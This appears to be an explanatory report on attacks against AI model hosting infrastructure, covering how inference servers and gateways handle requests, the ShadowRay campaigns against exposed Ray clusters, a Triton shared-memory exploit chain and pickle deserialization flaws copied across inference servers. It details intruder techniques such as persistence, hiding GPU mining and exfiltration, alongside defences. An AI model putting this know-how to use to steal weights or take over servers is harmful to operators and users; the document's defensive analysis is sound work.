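# Server compromise through unpatched software in AI model hosting: stolen weights, exposed conversations and altered outputs

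## How a hosted AI model is served and what an intruder can reach

A hosted AI model runs on servers that a company owns or rents, and people use it over a network through a chat page, an app or some other program. The model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the files can run the model without its owner's involvement. Answering users also requires a program that loads the files onto graphics processors (GPUs) and computes answers, plus the web servers, databases and login systems that any online service has.

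All of that software has flaws, and some let an outsider take over the machine. The intruder can then try to steal the weights, read other people's conversations, take passwords and keys stored on the same machine, or alter answers before they reach users. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse, and it does not change the server.

The software is large and changes quickly. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, counted 146,000 lines of code in vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, and 31 CVE numbers, the public identifiers of known software flaws. For PyTorch, the machine-learning library that much of this software uses, they counted 2.4 million lines and 18 CVE numbers. CVE counts depend partly on how hard people have looked for flaws, so they are a poor way to rank programs by safety. vLLM's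 developers also recorded about 7,500 code changes in a year, a pace that makes the code hard to audit.

### One request, there and back

Suppose an employee of an insurance company pastes a claimant's letter into the company's chat assistant and asks for a summary.

The web interface receives the letter first. It checks who the employee is, usually adds some standing instructions from the company (the system prompt), and saves the conversation in a database so that the employee can return to it later. The letter may therefore be stored on disk, alongside everyone else's chat histories and uploads, before any model has processed it. This data can leak without involving the model or even an intruder. In 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline for a time because a caching bug had let some users see the chat titles and histories of others, as Shi and colleagues recount.

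In many companies the request then passes through an AI gateway, a server between applications and models that holds the keys to model providers' services and forwards requests and answers. LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* describes the steps in one open-source gateway. The gateway checks the caller's "virtual key", which it issues in place of the provider's real key, first in a fast cache and then in a database. It also checks budgets and rate limits. A router picks one of the deployments listed under the requested model name, and the gateway translates the request into that provider's format and sends it on. If the call fails, the router retries on another deployment in the same group, then moves to a fallback group. The gateway does its logging in the background after sending the answer. The employee sees none of these steps, so anyone who can edit the routing settings can change which model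 answers without changing how the chat page looks.

LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys and credentials in the gateway's database but keeps its logs there in plain text. It also stores cached prompts and answers in plain text, wherever the operator has put the cache. According to LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs*, a separate setting controls whether the logs include the text of requests and responses. The encryption protects the provider keys from someone who steals only a copy of the database. It does little against someone who can run programs on the gateway, because the secret that decrypts the keys is normally stored in the gateway's environment variables, the settings that a program receives when it starts.

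If the insurer buys its model from an outside provider, the request now goes to that provider's servers, and the weights are never on the insurer's machines. An intruder on the insurer's gateway could steal keys and conversations but not weights. In the rest of this example, the insurer runs its own model.

The letter then reaches the inference server, the program that loads the weights and computes answers to requests. Examples include vLLM, NVIDIA's Triton, Ollama and LMDeploy. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes three kinds of process. An API server receives the request and splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model computes with. An engine core schedules the requests. GPU workers, one per GPU, load the weights and do the arithmetic, so a typical machine with four GPUs runs six processes. At this point there are two copies of the weights, one in storage and one in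 GPU memory. For a model with 405 billion weights, at two bytes each, a copy takes up roughly 810 gigabytes.

The engine core also manages the KV cache, the server's working memory of the conversations it is processing. *FailSafe* (2025), a paper on keeping model servers running, divides the work into two phases. In "prefill", the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, fills the cache and produces the first token of the answer. In "decoding", it produces the rest one token at a time, using the cached results so that it only has to process the newest token at each step. The cache holds numbers derived from the conversation rather than readable text, but tampering with it can still expose what a user wrote. In a laboratory test, Shi and colleagues used a known flaw in an old version of vLLM to alter the server's cache bookkeeping, and one test user's name appeared in another's answer.

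The answer goes back the way the request came. The inference server turns tokens into text and streams it to the gateway. The gateway passes it to the web interface, which displays and saves it. Each of these programs handles the text in readable form, so an intruder inside any of them can read or change it, even if the connections between them are encrypted. An ordinary chat answer also carries nothing that would let the employee check which model wrote it.

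| Stop | What sits there or passes through | What control of it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Web interface | Accounts, chat histories, uploads, system prompt | Reading past conversations, changing displayed answers |
| AI gateway | Provider keys, virtual keys, routing settings, logs, cached prompts and answers | Using models at the owner's expense, reading traffic, redirecting requests, rewriting answers |
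| Inference server | Requests and answers in plain text, weight files, cloud credentials, download tokens | Copying or replacing weights, reading live conversations, entering cloud storage |
| GPU | Weights in memory, KV cache | Recovering or mixing users' data, altering the model as it runs |

The last column is based on how the software works, not on whether anyone has done these things in a real attack, which varies from one to the next.

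### What a flaw gives an intruder

The worst outcome is remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs of their choice on a server over the network. On an inference server, the attacker can then read whatever the server program can read, which normally includes the weights.

Unsafe deserialization is a common way for an intruder to run code on a server. Programs send each other data as strings of bytes, which the receiving program turns back into objects. Some formats let the bytes include instructions that run during this step, so a program that accepts such data from a stranger also runs any code the stranger put in it. Files carry the same risk. According to vLLM's *Security*, the project's guidance for operators, vLLM loads the contents of its cache directories without checking their integrity, including formats that can run code. Anyone who can write to those directories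 may be able to take over the program.

Server-side request forgery is a narrower flaw that makes a server fetch addresses chosen by an attacker, including internal ones the attacker cannot reach directly. Chat servers are prone to it because users send them links. If the employee's request had contained a link to a photograph of the damaged car, vLLM would have fetched the photograph. LiteLLM also downloads images when a provider does not accept links. The vLLM project warns that a malicious user can supply an internal address instead, unless the operator restricts the permitted domains. That address could be the cloud metadata service, where a rented machine can get temporary credentials for the operator's cloud account. With those credentials, the attacker may be able to open the storage that holds the weights without running any code on the server.

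An intruder who controls one machine usually tries to reach others. Large models run on several machines, and by default vLLM does not encrypt the traffic between them. The project tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network. When vLLM uses Ray, a framework for running programs on a cluster, it copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to the workers. Those variables can include cloud storage keys. Segmentation limits how far an intruder gets by dividing the network so that a compromised machine can reach only what it needs.

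An intruder with a foothold may establish persistence, which is a way to keep or regain access after a restart, a clean-up or a patch, such as a hidden account or a stolen key that still works. The intruder may also attempt exfiltration, which means moving stolen data out of the victim's network. Egress control makes exfiltration harder by limiting where a server may send data and how much. It is more effective against the theft of hundreds of gigabytes of weights than the theft of a fifty-character key.

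A customer can copy a model without breaking into the server, by sending many prompts and training another model on the answers. This produces an imitation and leaves the original weights in place. Patches and segmentation don't prevent it because the customer needs only an account. Ordinary customers can also trigger some flaws in serving software. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker with no special access and found that valid requests arriving together in certain patterns could contaminate another user's output.

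### From discovery to an installed patch

A patch is a software change that removes a flaw, and a server is unpatched while it runs a version without the patch. At vLLM, patching starts with a private report on GitHub, which hosts the project's code. Under vLLM's *Vulnerability Management*, a small team then confirms the flaw, develops a fix with the maintainers, and publishes a new release and an advisory. The team is meant to publish the release as soon as possible after any information about the flaw becomes public.

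An advisory usually comes with a CVE number, assigned by an organisation that the international CVE programme authorises, and a CVSS score, which rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Public databases then list the affected versions. For example, *CVE-2026-48746* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database describes a flaw that lets someone use vLLM's interface without the operator's access key. It affects versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0. An operator can compare that range with the version on the server to decide whether to upgrade.

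The server can remain vulnerable at every one of these steps. An attacker may already know of the flaw before it is reported, and operators cannot install a fix while the maintainers are still writing it. Few defenders learn of the flaw before it is made public to everyone, including attackers. *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project* (Sidhpurwala, 2025) announced early notice of flaws, but only for distributors of open-source operating systems, so a company that downloads vLLM and runs it must still wait for publication. The patch may also be incomplete. The fix for one vLLM flaw only switched the affected feature off by default, so an operator who switched it back on was still exposed to attacks that take the server offline (GitLab, *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj*, 2026).

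Someone then has to install the fix, which on an inference server means restarting it and reloading the weights. The best figures on delay cover software of every kind. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company Verizon, which also sells security services, looked at about 13,000 organisations and at flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws confirmed to be used in attacks. Organisations had fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix had risen from 32 days to 43. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, and AI is cutting the time to exploit known flaws from months to hours. Researchers can observe that speed directly with honeypots,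 which are decoy servers set up to record attacks.

CISA has responded with shorter patching deadlines, which federal agencies must meet from December 7, 2026. Under a directive that CISA (2026) issued in June, the time allowed depends on whether the machine faces the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and how much control the attack gives. Agencies get three days when all four factors raise the risk, Cybersecurity Dive reports, and if the flaw gives total control they must also check whether an intruder has already got in. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for government use, is imposing matching rules on its providers. Neither set of rules normally applies to a private company that runs a model for its own staff.

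That check matters because a patch fixes the flaw but doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it. Under CISA's guidance, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, agencies collect the contents of a machine's memory before they patch it, because shutting the machine down destroys that evidence.

### Four reasons a server is open

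People describe very different servers as "vulnerable", and the remedy depends on which of four conditions holds.

**A patch exists but the operator has not installed it.** This problem looks widespread among AI servers. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) estimated that severe known flaws affected 45.6% of the publicly reachable language-model services it examined. The estimate comes from matching services in a search engine for internet-connected machines against the versions named in advisories. Nobody attacked the servers to check, and some may have had the affected feature switched off. Even if the true rate were half that, upgrading would be the cheapest defence available.

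When no patch exists yet, the operator can switch off the affected feature, block access to it or disconnect the machine. Otherwise, the operator depends on segmentation and egress control to limit the damage. Cybersecurity Dive notes that software makers sometimes need more than three days to write a patch, so the new federal deadline could force agencies to run without a system they rely on.

**The maker disputes that there is a flaw.** Ray is the best-known case in AI. Under its security model, anyone who can connect to a cluster can run any code on it. Critics consider this a security hole, but Ray's makers consider it the purpose of the product. PyTorch's functions for linking several machines are similar. According to the vLLM project, they accept connections from anywhere without checking authorisation, and PyTorch's developers intend this. In such cases, operators may never get a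 patch.

**Some servers run software that works as designed, but their operators have left them open to the internet.** *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) identified 320,102 publicly accessible language-model services across 15 software frameworks, and attributed the exposure to insecure default settings and operators' mistakes. The count includes any service a stranger can reach, whether or not anyone has broken into it, and some are presumably public on purpose. Setting a password is not always enough to protect a server. vLLM's access key covers only some of the server's functions, and in common configurations it does not cover one that updates the model's weights.

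The last two conditions overlap because in both, the software's makers assumed a private network and the operator did not provide one. People disagree about whether software that is dangerous on the open internet should include its own access controls, but the practical advice is the same either way. The vLLM project recommends putting a separate server in front of the inference server to pass on requests for a short list of permitted functions and block the rest.

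## Ray clusters, 2023 to 2025: attacks through a flaw that its makers dispute

Companies use Ray to run jobs that are too big for one machine. Ray's documentation lists libraries for preparing data, training models, tuning them and serving them to users, so one cluster may hold a company's training data, its unfinished models and the models its customers are using.

A cluster has a head node, which receives and schedules work, and worker nodes, which do most of the work. A developer sends a job to the head node's job interface, part of the web dashboard that also shows how busy the machines are. The job is a command, usually with program files attached. Ray finds machines with enough free processors and runs the command on them.

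Ray doesn't check what the command does, and it is hard to see how it could, because a training run is an arbitrary program that reads files, opens network connections and fills up GPUs, much as a malicious job does. Until late 2025, open-source Ray didn't check who had sent the job either, as Saglam (2025) acknowledged in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, a post for Anyscale, which develops Ray. Anyone who could connect to the job interface could therefore run programs on the cluster without exploiting a bug.

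### Vulnerability or feature

Researchers at the security firm Bishop Fox discovered the flaw in August 2023, according to *CVE-2023-48022*, an entry in the cloud-security company Wiz's database. The entry dates the first attacks to September, two months before the public CVE record. According to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*, Bishop Fox warned that an attacker could take any data, scripts or files stored in a cluster. On rented cloud machines, the attacker could also get highly privileged credentials for the owner's account.

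On November 30, 2023, Anyscale replied in *Update on Ray CVEs* to researchers' reports of five flaws. It had already fixed four. It declined to treat the fifth, the missing authentication, as a flaw because Ray is "designed to provide arbitrary remote code execution (RCE) as-a-service".

Anyscale argues that a vulnerability normally lets people do something they had no permission to do. One of the four repaired bugs let a malformed web request run code through the dashboard, but anyone who could send that request could also have submitted the same code as an ordinary job, so the bug gave them no new ability. On this view, the security boundary is the outer edge of the cluster, and operators have to keep untrusted machines from reaching it. Anyscale had considered adding a login but held back, fearing that users would rely on it too much and neglect network security. It later promised to add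 one anyway as an extra layer, on the grounds that "reasonable minds can differ".

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) put the opposite case in *ShadowRay 2.0*, a report for the security company Oligo. They agree that Ray's behaviour is safe on a trusted network, but object that operators often put Ray on the internet anyway and have no fixed version to install because the flaw is disputed. They add that code scanners won't catch the problem, since the code works as its makers intended. Oligo has a commercial interest in that last point because it sells software that monitors running programs, but the point seems right.

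Entries in the public databases are mostly closer to Oligo's view, though they record the disagreement. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), in Google's database of open-source flaws, is marked as disputed and repeats Anyscale's position, but has a CVSS score of 9.8. GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) gives the same score and adds that no solution is available. Red Hat's *Bug 2387122 (CVE-2023-48022)* (2025) tracks it as a high-severity bug.

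Two OSV entries for the flaw disagree on which versions are affected. The first names only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the two versions in Bishop Fox's report. The second, *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), comes from GitHub's advisory database and covers every version up to 2.49.2. An automated check that used only the first entry would pass a cluster running Ray 2.30, which the second would flag. Neither entry indicates whether a stranger can reach a particular cluster's job interface. Outsiders can attack a cluster newer than 2.8.0 if it is on the open internet without a login, but a cluster running 2.8.0 on a sealed network is safe from them.

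Anyscale's reasoning about privilege holds for people the operator meant to let in. The attackers in both campaigns were outsiders, and because there was no login, they could take control of a cluster once they found it.

### The first campaign

Oligo reported the first campaign in March 2024 and named it ShadowRay. It said attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers, mined cryptocurrency on them and stolen secrets and data. MITRE's *ShadowRay (C0045)*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, describes how the attackers mined on the victims' GPUs, read the file in which Linux keeps password hashes, and downloaded a tool to gain full administrator rights. MITRE cites Oligo for all of this, so the entry isn't independent confirmation.

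Anyscale responded within the month by releasing a tool that helps operators find open ports. It described the affected clusters as misconfigured and did not add a login.

### The second campaign, step by step

In early November 2025 Oligo noticed new attacks on Ray clusters by a different group. Some evidence suggested that the group had been active since September 2024. Much of what Oligo learned came from the victims' dashboards. Ray keeps a history of jobs and their output, which anyone can read on an open cluster.

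To find open clusters, the attackers first sent a small job to addresses across the internet. The job only made the receiving machine contact a server that logged the call. A call showed that the machine would run a stranger's code and could make outgoing connections.

The attackers then submitted real jobs. Some collected basic facts about the machine, and some went ahead only if it had at least four processors, a threshold the attackers later raised to eight. When a job failed, Ray recorded the error message in the job's log, where the attackers could read it and correct their code. Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote much of that code. This is plausible, but they infer it from the code's style, specifically its structure, its needless documentation and one comment that reads like the answer to a request.

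The attackers did not need another break-in to spread through a cluster. Their program got a list of every running machine from Ray and scheduled a copy of itself on each one. Ray's scheduler is designed to run jobs across a cluster, and it handled this one like any other.

To keep their access, the attackers scheduled a task on each machine to download their latest script from GitLab every 15 minutes and run it. They also installed fake system services, altered a file that runs whenever a user opens a command line, and added their own login key to the administrator's account. They opened reverse shells, in which the victim's machine connects out to the attacker and gives them a command line. Oligo saw one stay open for 22 hours.

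The malicious programs had names that looked like parts of Linux or like a network service that administrators would expect to see. The attackers' code counted the cluster's processors and requested 60% of them. On at least one large cluster, this left about 60% of the machines fully busy and the rest not, which explains why Oligo reports both a limit of about 60% and compromised machines running at full load. GPU use was better hidden. On one cluster, the dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while 23.9 gigabytes of their memory was in use, because the miner ran outside the part of the system that Ray measures.

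The attackers did all of this to mine cryptocurrency. They looked for clusters with NVIDIA's A100 chips, which Oligo says cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent. They sent the mining traffic over the port that websites use for encrypted connections. Other criminal groups had found the same clusters, so the attackers' scripts stopped rival miners and blocked their connections. During the second phase, the group ranked first among more than 100 miners in its mining pool.

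The attackers also used some compromised clusters to search for more open clusters, which made the campaign spread somewhat like a worm. They used others to flood websites with traffic.

GitLab removed the attackers' account on November 5, after Oligo reported it. By November 10 the attackers had moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked them on November 17, and they had a new account within two hours. Removing an account cut infected machines off from that source of updates, but it left the clusters open to attack, so the attackers could still submit new jobs.

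### What the attackers could reach

Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at more than 230,000 in one part of their report and over 200,000 in another. The figures come from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Some of the servers are honeypots, and Oligo confirmed only an unspecified portion as vulnerable or compromised. The report also describes a few thousand exposed servers at the time of the first campaign and a tenfold increase since, which would give tens of thousands rather than 200,000. The total is a safer estimate of how many machines looked like Ray from outside than of how many were victims.

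The individual cases are better evidence, because Oligo's researchers could see the machines and the jobs. By their account some compromised clusters had thousands of machines, and renting one of these clusters would have cost more than $3 million a year. Another server was connected to a network drive that held a 240 GB compressed archive of source code, models and datasets, several years of a company's work. (A caption adds that the archive would expand to petabytes. That would mean shrinking the data more than four thousandfold, and model weights hardly compress at all, so this is probably a slip.)

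Oligo saw the attackers steal the login for a MySQL database from a job's environment variables and configuration files. The login gave full control of the database, which supported a working application. Other compromised machines held cloud credentials and access tokens that the attackers could have read.

Oligo found proprietary models on some of the compromised machines, and Lumelsky and Elbaz write that attackers "could steal them". An intruder who controls a machine can read the model files on it, but Lumelsky and Elbaz don't report that anyone copied a model from those machines or from the drive with the archive. Showing theft would require more evidence, such as a record of a large outgoing transfer or a copy of the model turning up elsewhere. The attackers' visible interest was in mining, which earns money on any powerful machine and doesn't require a buyer for a stolen model.

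The attackers could also see requests that users sent to applications running on the clusters, but Oligo doesn't describe anyone collecting them.

### Closing the network

Operators had no fixed version to upgrade to, so they had to keep strangers from connecting. Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend first setting the server program to listen on a single private address that the internet can't reach, rather than on every network connection the machine has, which can include a public one. Firewall rules should then block everyone who doesn't need the cluster. If people outside the private network need the dashboard, the operator should put it behind a proxy, a server that checks who sent a request before passing it on. Any of these measures, properly set up, would have blocked the attackers' first job.

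Operators can make small mistakes in securing a Ray cluster without noticing, and Anyscale's port checker may not reveal them. The checker runs on a machine in the cluster, lists the ports Ray is using, and has an outside server try to connect to them. It doesn't test what is listening on a port or whether a login is required, so a successful connection doesn't prove that a stranger could run a job. If the connection fails, Ray may still be exposed, because a firewall may forward a different outside port to it.

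The inference server Ollama can be exposed in an even less obvious way. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that following Ollama's standard instructions for Docker, a tool that runs programs in isolated packages, opens the server's port to other machines, and that Docker routes this traffic around a common Linux firewall. An administrator who has set a rule to block the port may therefore wrongly believe the server is closed.

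One solution is to apply Ray's recommended network rules to clusters by default, rather than leave the decision to individual teams. Red Hat does this in its OpenShift AI platform, through what it calls a controlled network environment. This helps because the problem arises mainly when people don't follow the documentation.

Segmentation needs to limit what a Ray cluster as a whole can reach, because it can do little inside the cluster. The machines there must accept work from each other, and the attackers spread through that same channel. The attackers could reach the 240 GB archive because the machine had access to a drive holding years of the company's work, and the stolen database login was so damaging because it carried full rights. Giving each cluster only the files and permissions its jobs need would have reduced both losses without any change to Ray.

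Egress control would also have hindered this campaign, since the first callback, script downloads, reverse shells and mining all depended on outgoing connections. A rule allowing all encrypted web traffic would still have let much of it through, because the attackers used GitLab and GitHub, which many research clusters contact every day, and the mining traffic used the ordinary web port. A short list of approved destinations would have blocked more, but a cluster that fetches its own code from GitHub would have had to allow access to the site or use internal copies.

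Blocking the job interface after an attack doesn't remove the intruder. The scheduled task, the fake services and the reverse shells all connect outward, so a rule against incoming connections doesn't affect them. The operator has to rebuild the machines and replace every credential that was on them.

### The login Ray added

Anyscale kept its promise after almost two years. Saglam announced token authentication on November 21, 2025, three days after Oligo published its report. Every machine in a cluster, and every person or program that uses the cluster, shares a secret token, which Ray checks on each request. Ray's instructions show a job being refused because it was sent without the token. The same check would have blocked the attackers' test jobs.

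But operators had to switch it on, so a company that only upgraded to version 2.52.0 was as exposed as before. Ray's *Token Authentication*, which documents the design introduced in that version, lists "disabled" as the default, although Saglam called the feature "opt-out", which normally means that it is active unless someone disables it.

The default has changed in stages since then. According to Ray's documentation, from version 2.59 a script that starts a new cluster on its own machine gets a token automatically. When someone starts a head node by hand, Ray turns authentication on if a token already exists; otherwise it gives a warning and starts the cluster without authentication. Version 2.61 extends the default to every cluster, including those with many machines, but in mid-November 2026 the documentation for Ray's stable release still described this as an upcoming change. The order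 is understandable, because distributing one secret to hundreds of machines is harder than creating it on one, but large remote clusters, the kind that attracted the miners, get the default last.

According to Ray's development documentation, a head node in version 2.61 won't start without a token unless the operator has explicitly disabled authentication. Version 2.61 would be the first to close the hole by default on all clusters, three years after the CVE record appeared.

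Ray's documentation describes the token's limits. The token doesn't expire, and Ray stores it as plain text. Unless the operator encrypts the connection, the token also crosses the network as plain text, where an eavesdropper can copy it. The documentation advises keeping it in a file rather than an environment variable, which other code on the machine can read. That is sensible, given where the attackers found the database login. Anyone who obtains the token can run any job, so Anyscale's original advice to isolate the cluster still applies. Users may still rely on the token and neglect the network, as Anyscale feared, but a poorly isolated cluster is better protected with a token than without one.

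### What internet scans count

Ray is one of many AI programs that operators leave open to the internet. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, which are addresses where an AI service responds. Only 2%, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires credentials before the web server responds. Mysterium sells VPN connections, which are one way to keep a server off the public internet.

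The total is hard to compare with other counts. Oligo's count for Ray alone was about six times as large, and the academic survey *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* found nearly nine times as many services. Security alone can't explain such large differences, and much of the gap must come from which programs the researchers looked for, how they recognised them and how long they searched.

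Counts of exposed servers running a single program vary just as widely. For Ollama, Tailscale's *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025) describes a search by Cisco's Talos team that found about 1,100 servers. In January 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported 175,000, from the study behind SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*. A month later LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 with no authentication. The SentinelOne study, made with the scanning company Censys, included every host seen over 293 days, whereas LeakIX counted those open at the time. About a third of SentinelOne's hosts were on telecom and home networks, where addresses often change, so one machine may appear more than once. Because the methods differ, these figures can't reliably show a trend. Repeated measurements by one company are a better basis, such as the nine months of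 Censys data in Underhill (2026), *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*, though a count can still rise partly because the scanner has been updated to recognise more products.

Mysterium's 2% figure covers only endpoints that a scan could find, which excludes servers behind a firewall or on a private network. It also counts only HTTP gates, and some services let anyone load their front page but require a key before doing any work. The figure therefore can't show that 98% of AI servers lack protection.

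Requiring a login does not always protect a server either. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that Wiz tested 3,074 exposed AI gateways and that 294 of them accepted the example administrator key. A scan that checked only whether a login existed would have counted those 294 as protected.

Only some reachable servers are useful to an attacker. About 20% of the Ollama servers in the Talos search were actively hosting models that strangers could use. Intruder, a security company, sent a test prompt to more than 5,000 Ollama servers, and 31% answered. An idle server still carries some risk, because a stranger may be able to load a model onto it or replace one that its owner uses later.

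In the most informative scan, on November 10, 2026, the security company Rapid7 checked the model lists of 7,675 open Ollama servers for signs of earlier access by outsiders. It found them on 4,209 servers, or 54.8%, Cornelißen reports. Some lists included models whose names looked like markers left by a visitor. On 1,817 servers, somebody had loaded a model from a bare internet address, which shows whoever runs that address that the server accepts commands from outsiders and can connect outward. The attackers on Ray had learned the same two things from their callbacks.

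On 55 servers the model names contained encoded paths to sensitive files, such as password files and cloud settings. The names show which files somebody was trying to get, but not whether they succeeded, and Rapid7 didn't know which of the servers ran a version of Ollama with a flaw that would have allowed it. An intruder can also delete entries from the list of models, so a list with no suspicious names is weak evidence that a server wasn't attacked.

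*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys run for Vectoral, a company that sells fraud detection. The decoys imitated misconfigured LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers, and the first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Roughly three quarters of the requests gathered information about the servers, for instance by listing models or checking versions, and only about 6% of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything. Strangers are therefore likely to find a server that is opened just for an afternoon's test, and will probably record which version it runs.

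## NVIDIA Triton and the flaws copied between inference servers

Ray runs any program a visitor submits, so its attackers did not need a bug. An inference server is supposed to accept only requests for answers, so an outsider has to find a flaw in it to run code. Researchers found many such flaws in 2025 and 2026, often the same one in several products. They studied code and built demonstrations, and did not report criminals exploiting the flaws.

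### The Triton chain

Triton is NVIDIA's open-source inference server. It can run models built with many frameworks because it has a separate component, called a backend, for each. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how three flaws (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334) could together let an outsider take control of the server without logging in.

The chain starts in the Python backend. Some other backends depend on it, so an operator who has never deployed a Python model may still be running it. One of the backend's two processes receives requests, and the other loads and runs the model. They exchange messages through shared memory, a region of the machine's memory that both can open by name. This is fast, but safe only while outsiders don't know the name, which includes a long random identifier.

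Wiz found that an attacker could learn the memory region's full name by sending an unusually large request. The backend would fail to make room for the request and return an error message containing the name. On its own this leak is minor, because a remote attacker can't open memory on someone else's machine.

Triton, however, has a public feature that lets a client put its input in a shared memory region and give Triton the region's name. Triton then reads the input from there and writes the answer back, which avoids sending large amounts of data over the network. Triton didn't check whether the region belonged to the client or was one of its own. An attacker could therefore register the backend's private region under the leaked name, then send ordinary inference requests that used it for input or output. Triton had permission to open the region, so it did the reading and writing for the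 attacker. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, in which someone tricks a program into using rights that they lack.

The attacker could now read and alter the backend's internal messages and the data structures that control them. Wiz describes two ways to run code from there. The attacker could overwrite stored memory addresses, so that the backend reads or writes outside the region, or forge internal messages that the backend then processes.

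Wiz withheld the details of this last step. Its account of the leak and of the access to private memory is specific enough for others to check, but readers have to take the full takeover partly on trust. NVIDIA patched the chain and assigned it three CVE numbers, which is good supporting evidence. Wiz lists stolen models, intercepted user data, altered answers and attacks on the rest of the network as possible consequences. All are plausible once an attacker can run code on an inference server, but Wiz doesn't report having done any of them. Some of the harm may not require the withheld step. The backend uses the same kind of shared memory for inference, so an attacker who could read and write there might have been able to see or change other users' data.

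Wiz reported the chain on May 15, 2025, and NVIDIA acknowledged it the next day. Eighty-one days after the report, on August 4, NVIDIA released the fix in version 25.07 and Wiz published its description of the chain. Operators have to upgrade both the server and the Python backend. Those who waited were at greater risk than before, because anyone could now read how the first two steps worked.

Blocking any one step would have stopped the attack. An operator could have done this without a patch by putting a proxy in front of Triton that allowed inference requests but blocked shared-memory registration. The vLLM project recommends the same arrangement for its own server. Blocking shared-memory registration would not have slowed requests from customers who connect over a network, since they can't place data in the server's memory anyway.

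### One unsafe line in many programs

The processes that run a large model have to exchange messages, and many inference servers use the open-source library ZeroMQ for this. ZeroMQ's Python version has a convenience function that receives a message and turns it back into a Python object.

That function uses pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, explains that pickle allows unsafe deserialization because Python carries out the instructions in a pickle as it reads them. If the program accepts messages from the network without checking who sent them, an attacker can take it over with a single message.

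*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025), another report for Oligo, describes finding this combination in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. Oligo then checked other inference software and found nearly the same code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. Some of it was copied outright. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

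The evidence for copying is strong in those two cases and weaker in the others. The Hacker News (2025) calls the Llama flaw the root cause, but Lumelsky only shows that Oligo found it there first, not that vLLM or NVIDIA took their code from Meta. Programmers who needed to send Python objects between machines could easily have chosen the same convenient function independently. Every project that copied the code needs to be warned, but if programmers chose the function on their own, the problem is better dealt with in the library. The Hacker News reports that the developers of ZeroMQ's Python version have addressed the issue there too.

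The projects responded in quite different ways:

| Program | Flaw | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a plain-data format, in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default, May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on who sent each message, May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact plain-data format, June 2025 |
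| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | No CVE number | Still vulnerable in November 2025 |
| SGLang | Several since 2025 | Incomplete fixes by November 2025; pickle still the default in July 2026 |

Meta and Modular made the most thorough repairs by switching to plain-data formats, which contain no instructions for an attacker to abuse. NVIDIA used HMAC, a code computed from the message and a secret key, so the receiver can reject messages from anyone without the key. An intruder who has already taken the key from one of the machines can still send messages that the receiver accepts. vLLM's change protects operators as long as they don't switch back to the old engine. Sarathi-Serve is a research framework, so fewer companies are likely to depend on it.

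Oligo recorded working demonstrations of code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server. For the other programs, Lumelsky relies on the code being nearly identical, which is reasonable but doesn't establish how many installations an attacker could reach. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet and says some clearly belonged to production inference servers. It identified these connections by the greeting ZeroMQ sends when a connection opens. The greeting doesn't show whether the program behind it uses pickle, and plenty of software unrelated to AI uses ZeroMQ, so the total doesn't measure how many AI servers are vulnerable. Lumelsky also lists well-known companies that use SGLang, but the list doesn't show that any of them had exposed the flaw.

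The same pattern has kept appearing elsewhere. According to Averlon's *CVE-2025-29783*, a vLLM feature for sharing the KV cache between machines had it until version 0.8.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) describes it in KTransformers, another program for running language models, up to version 0.5.3.

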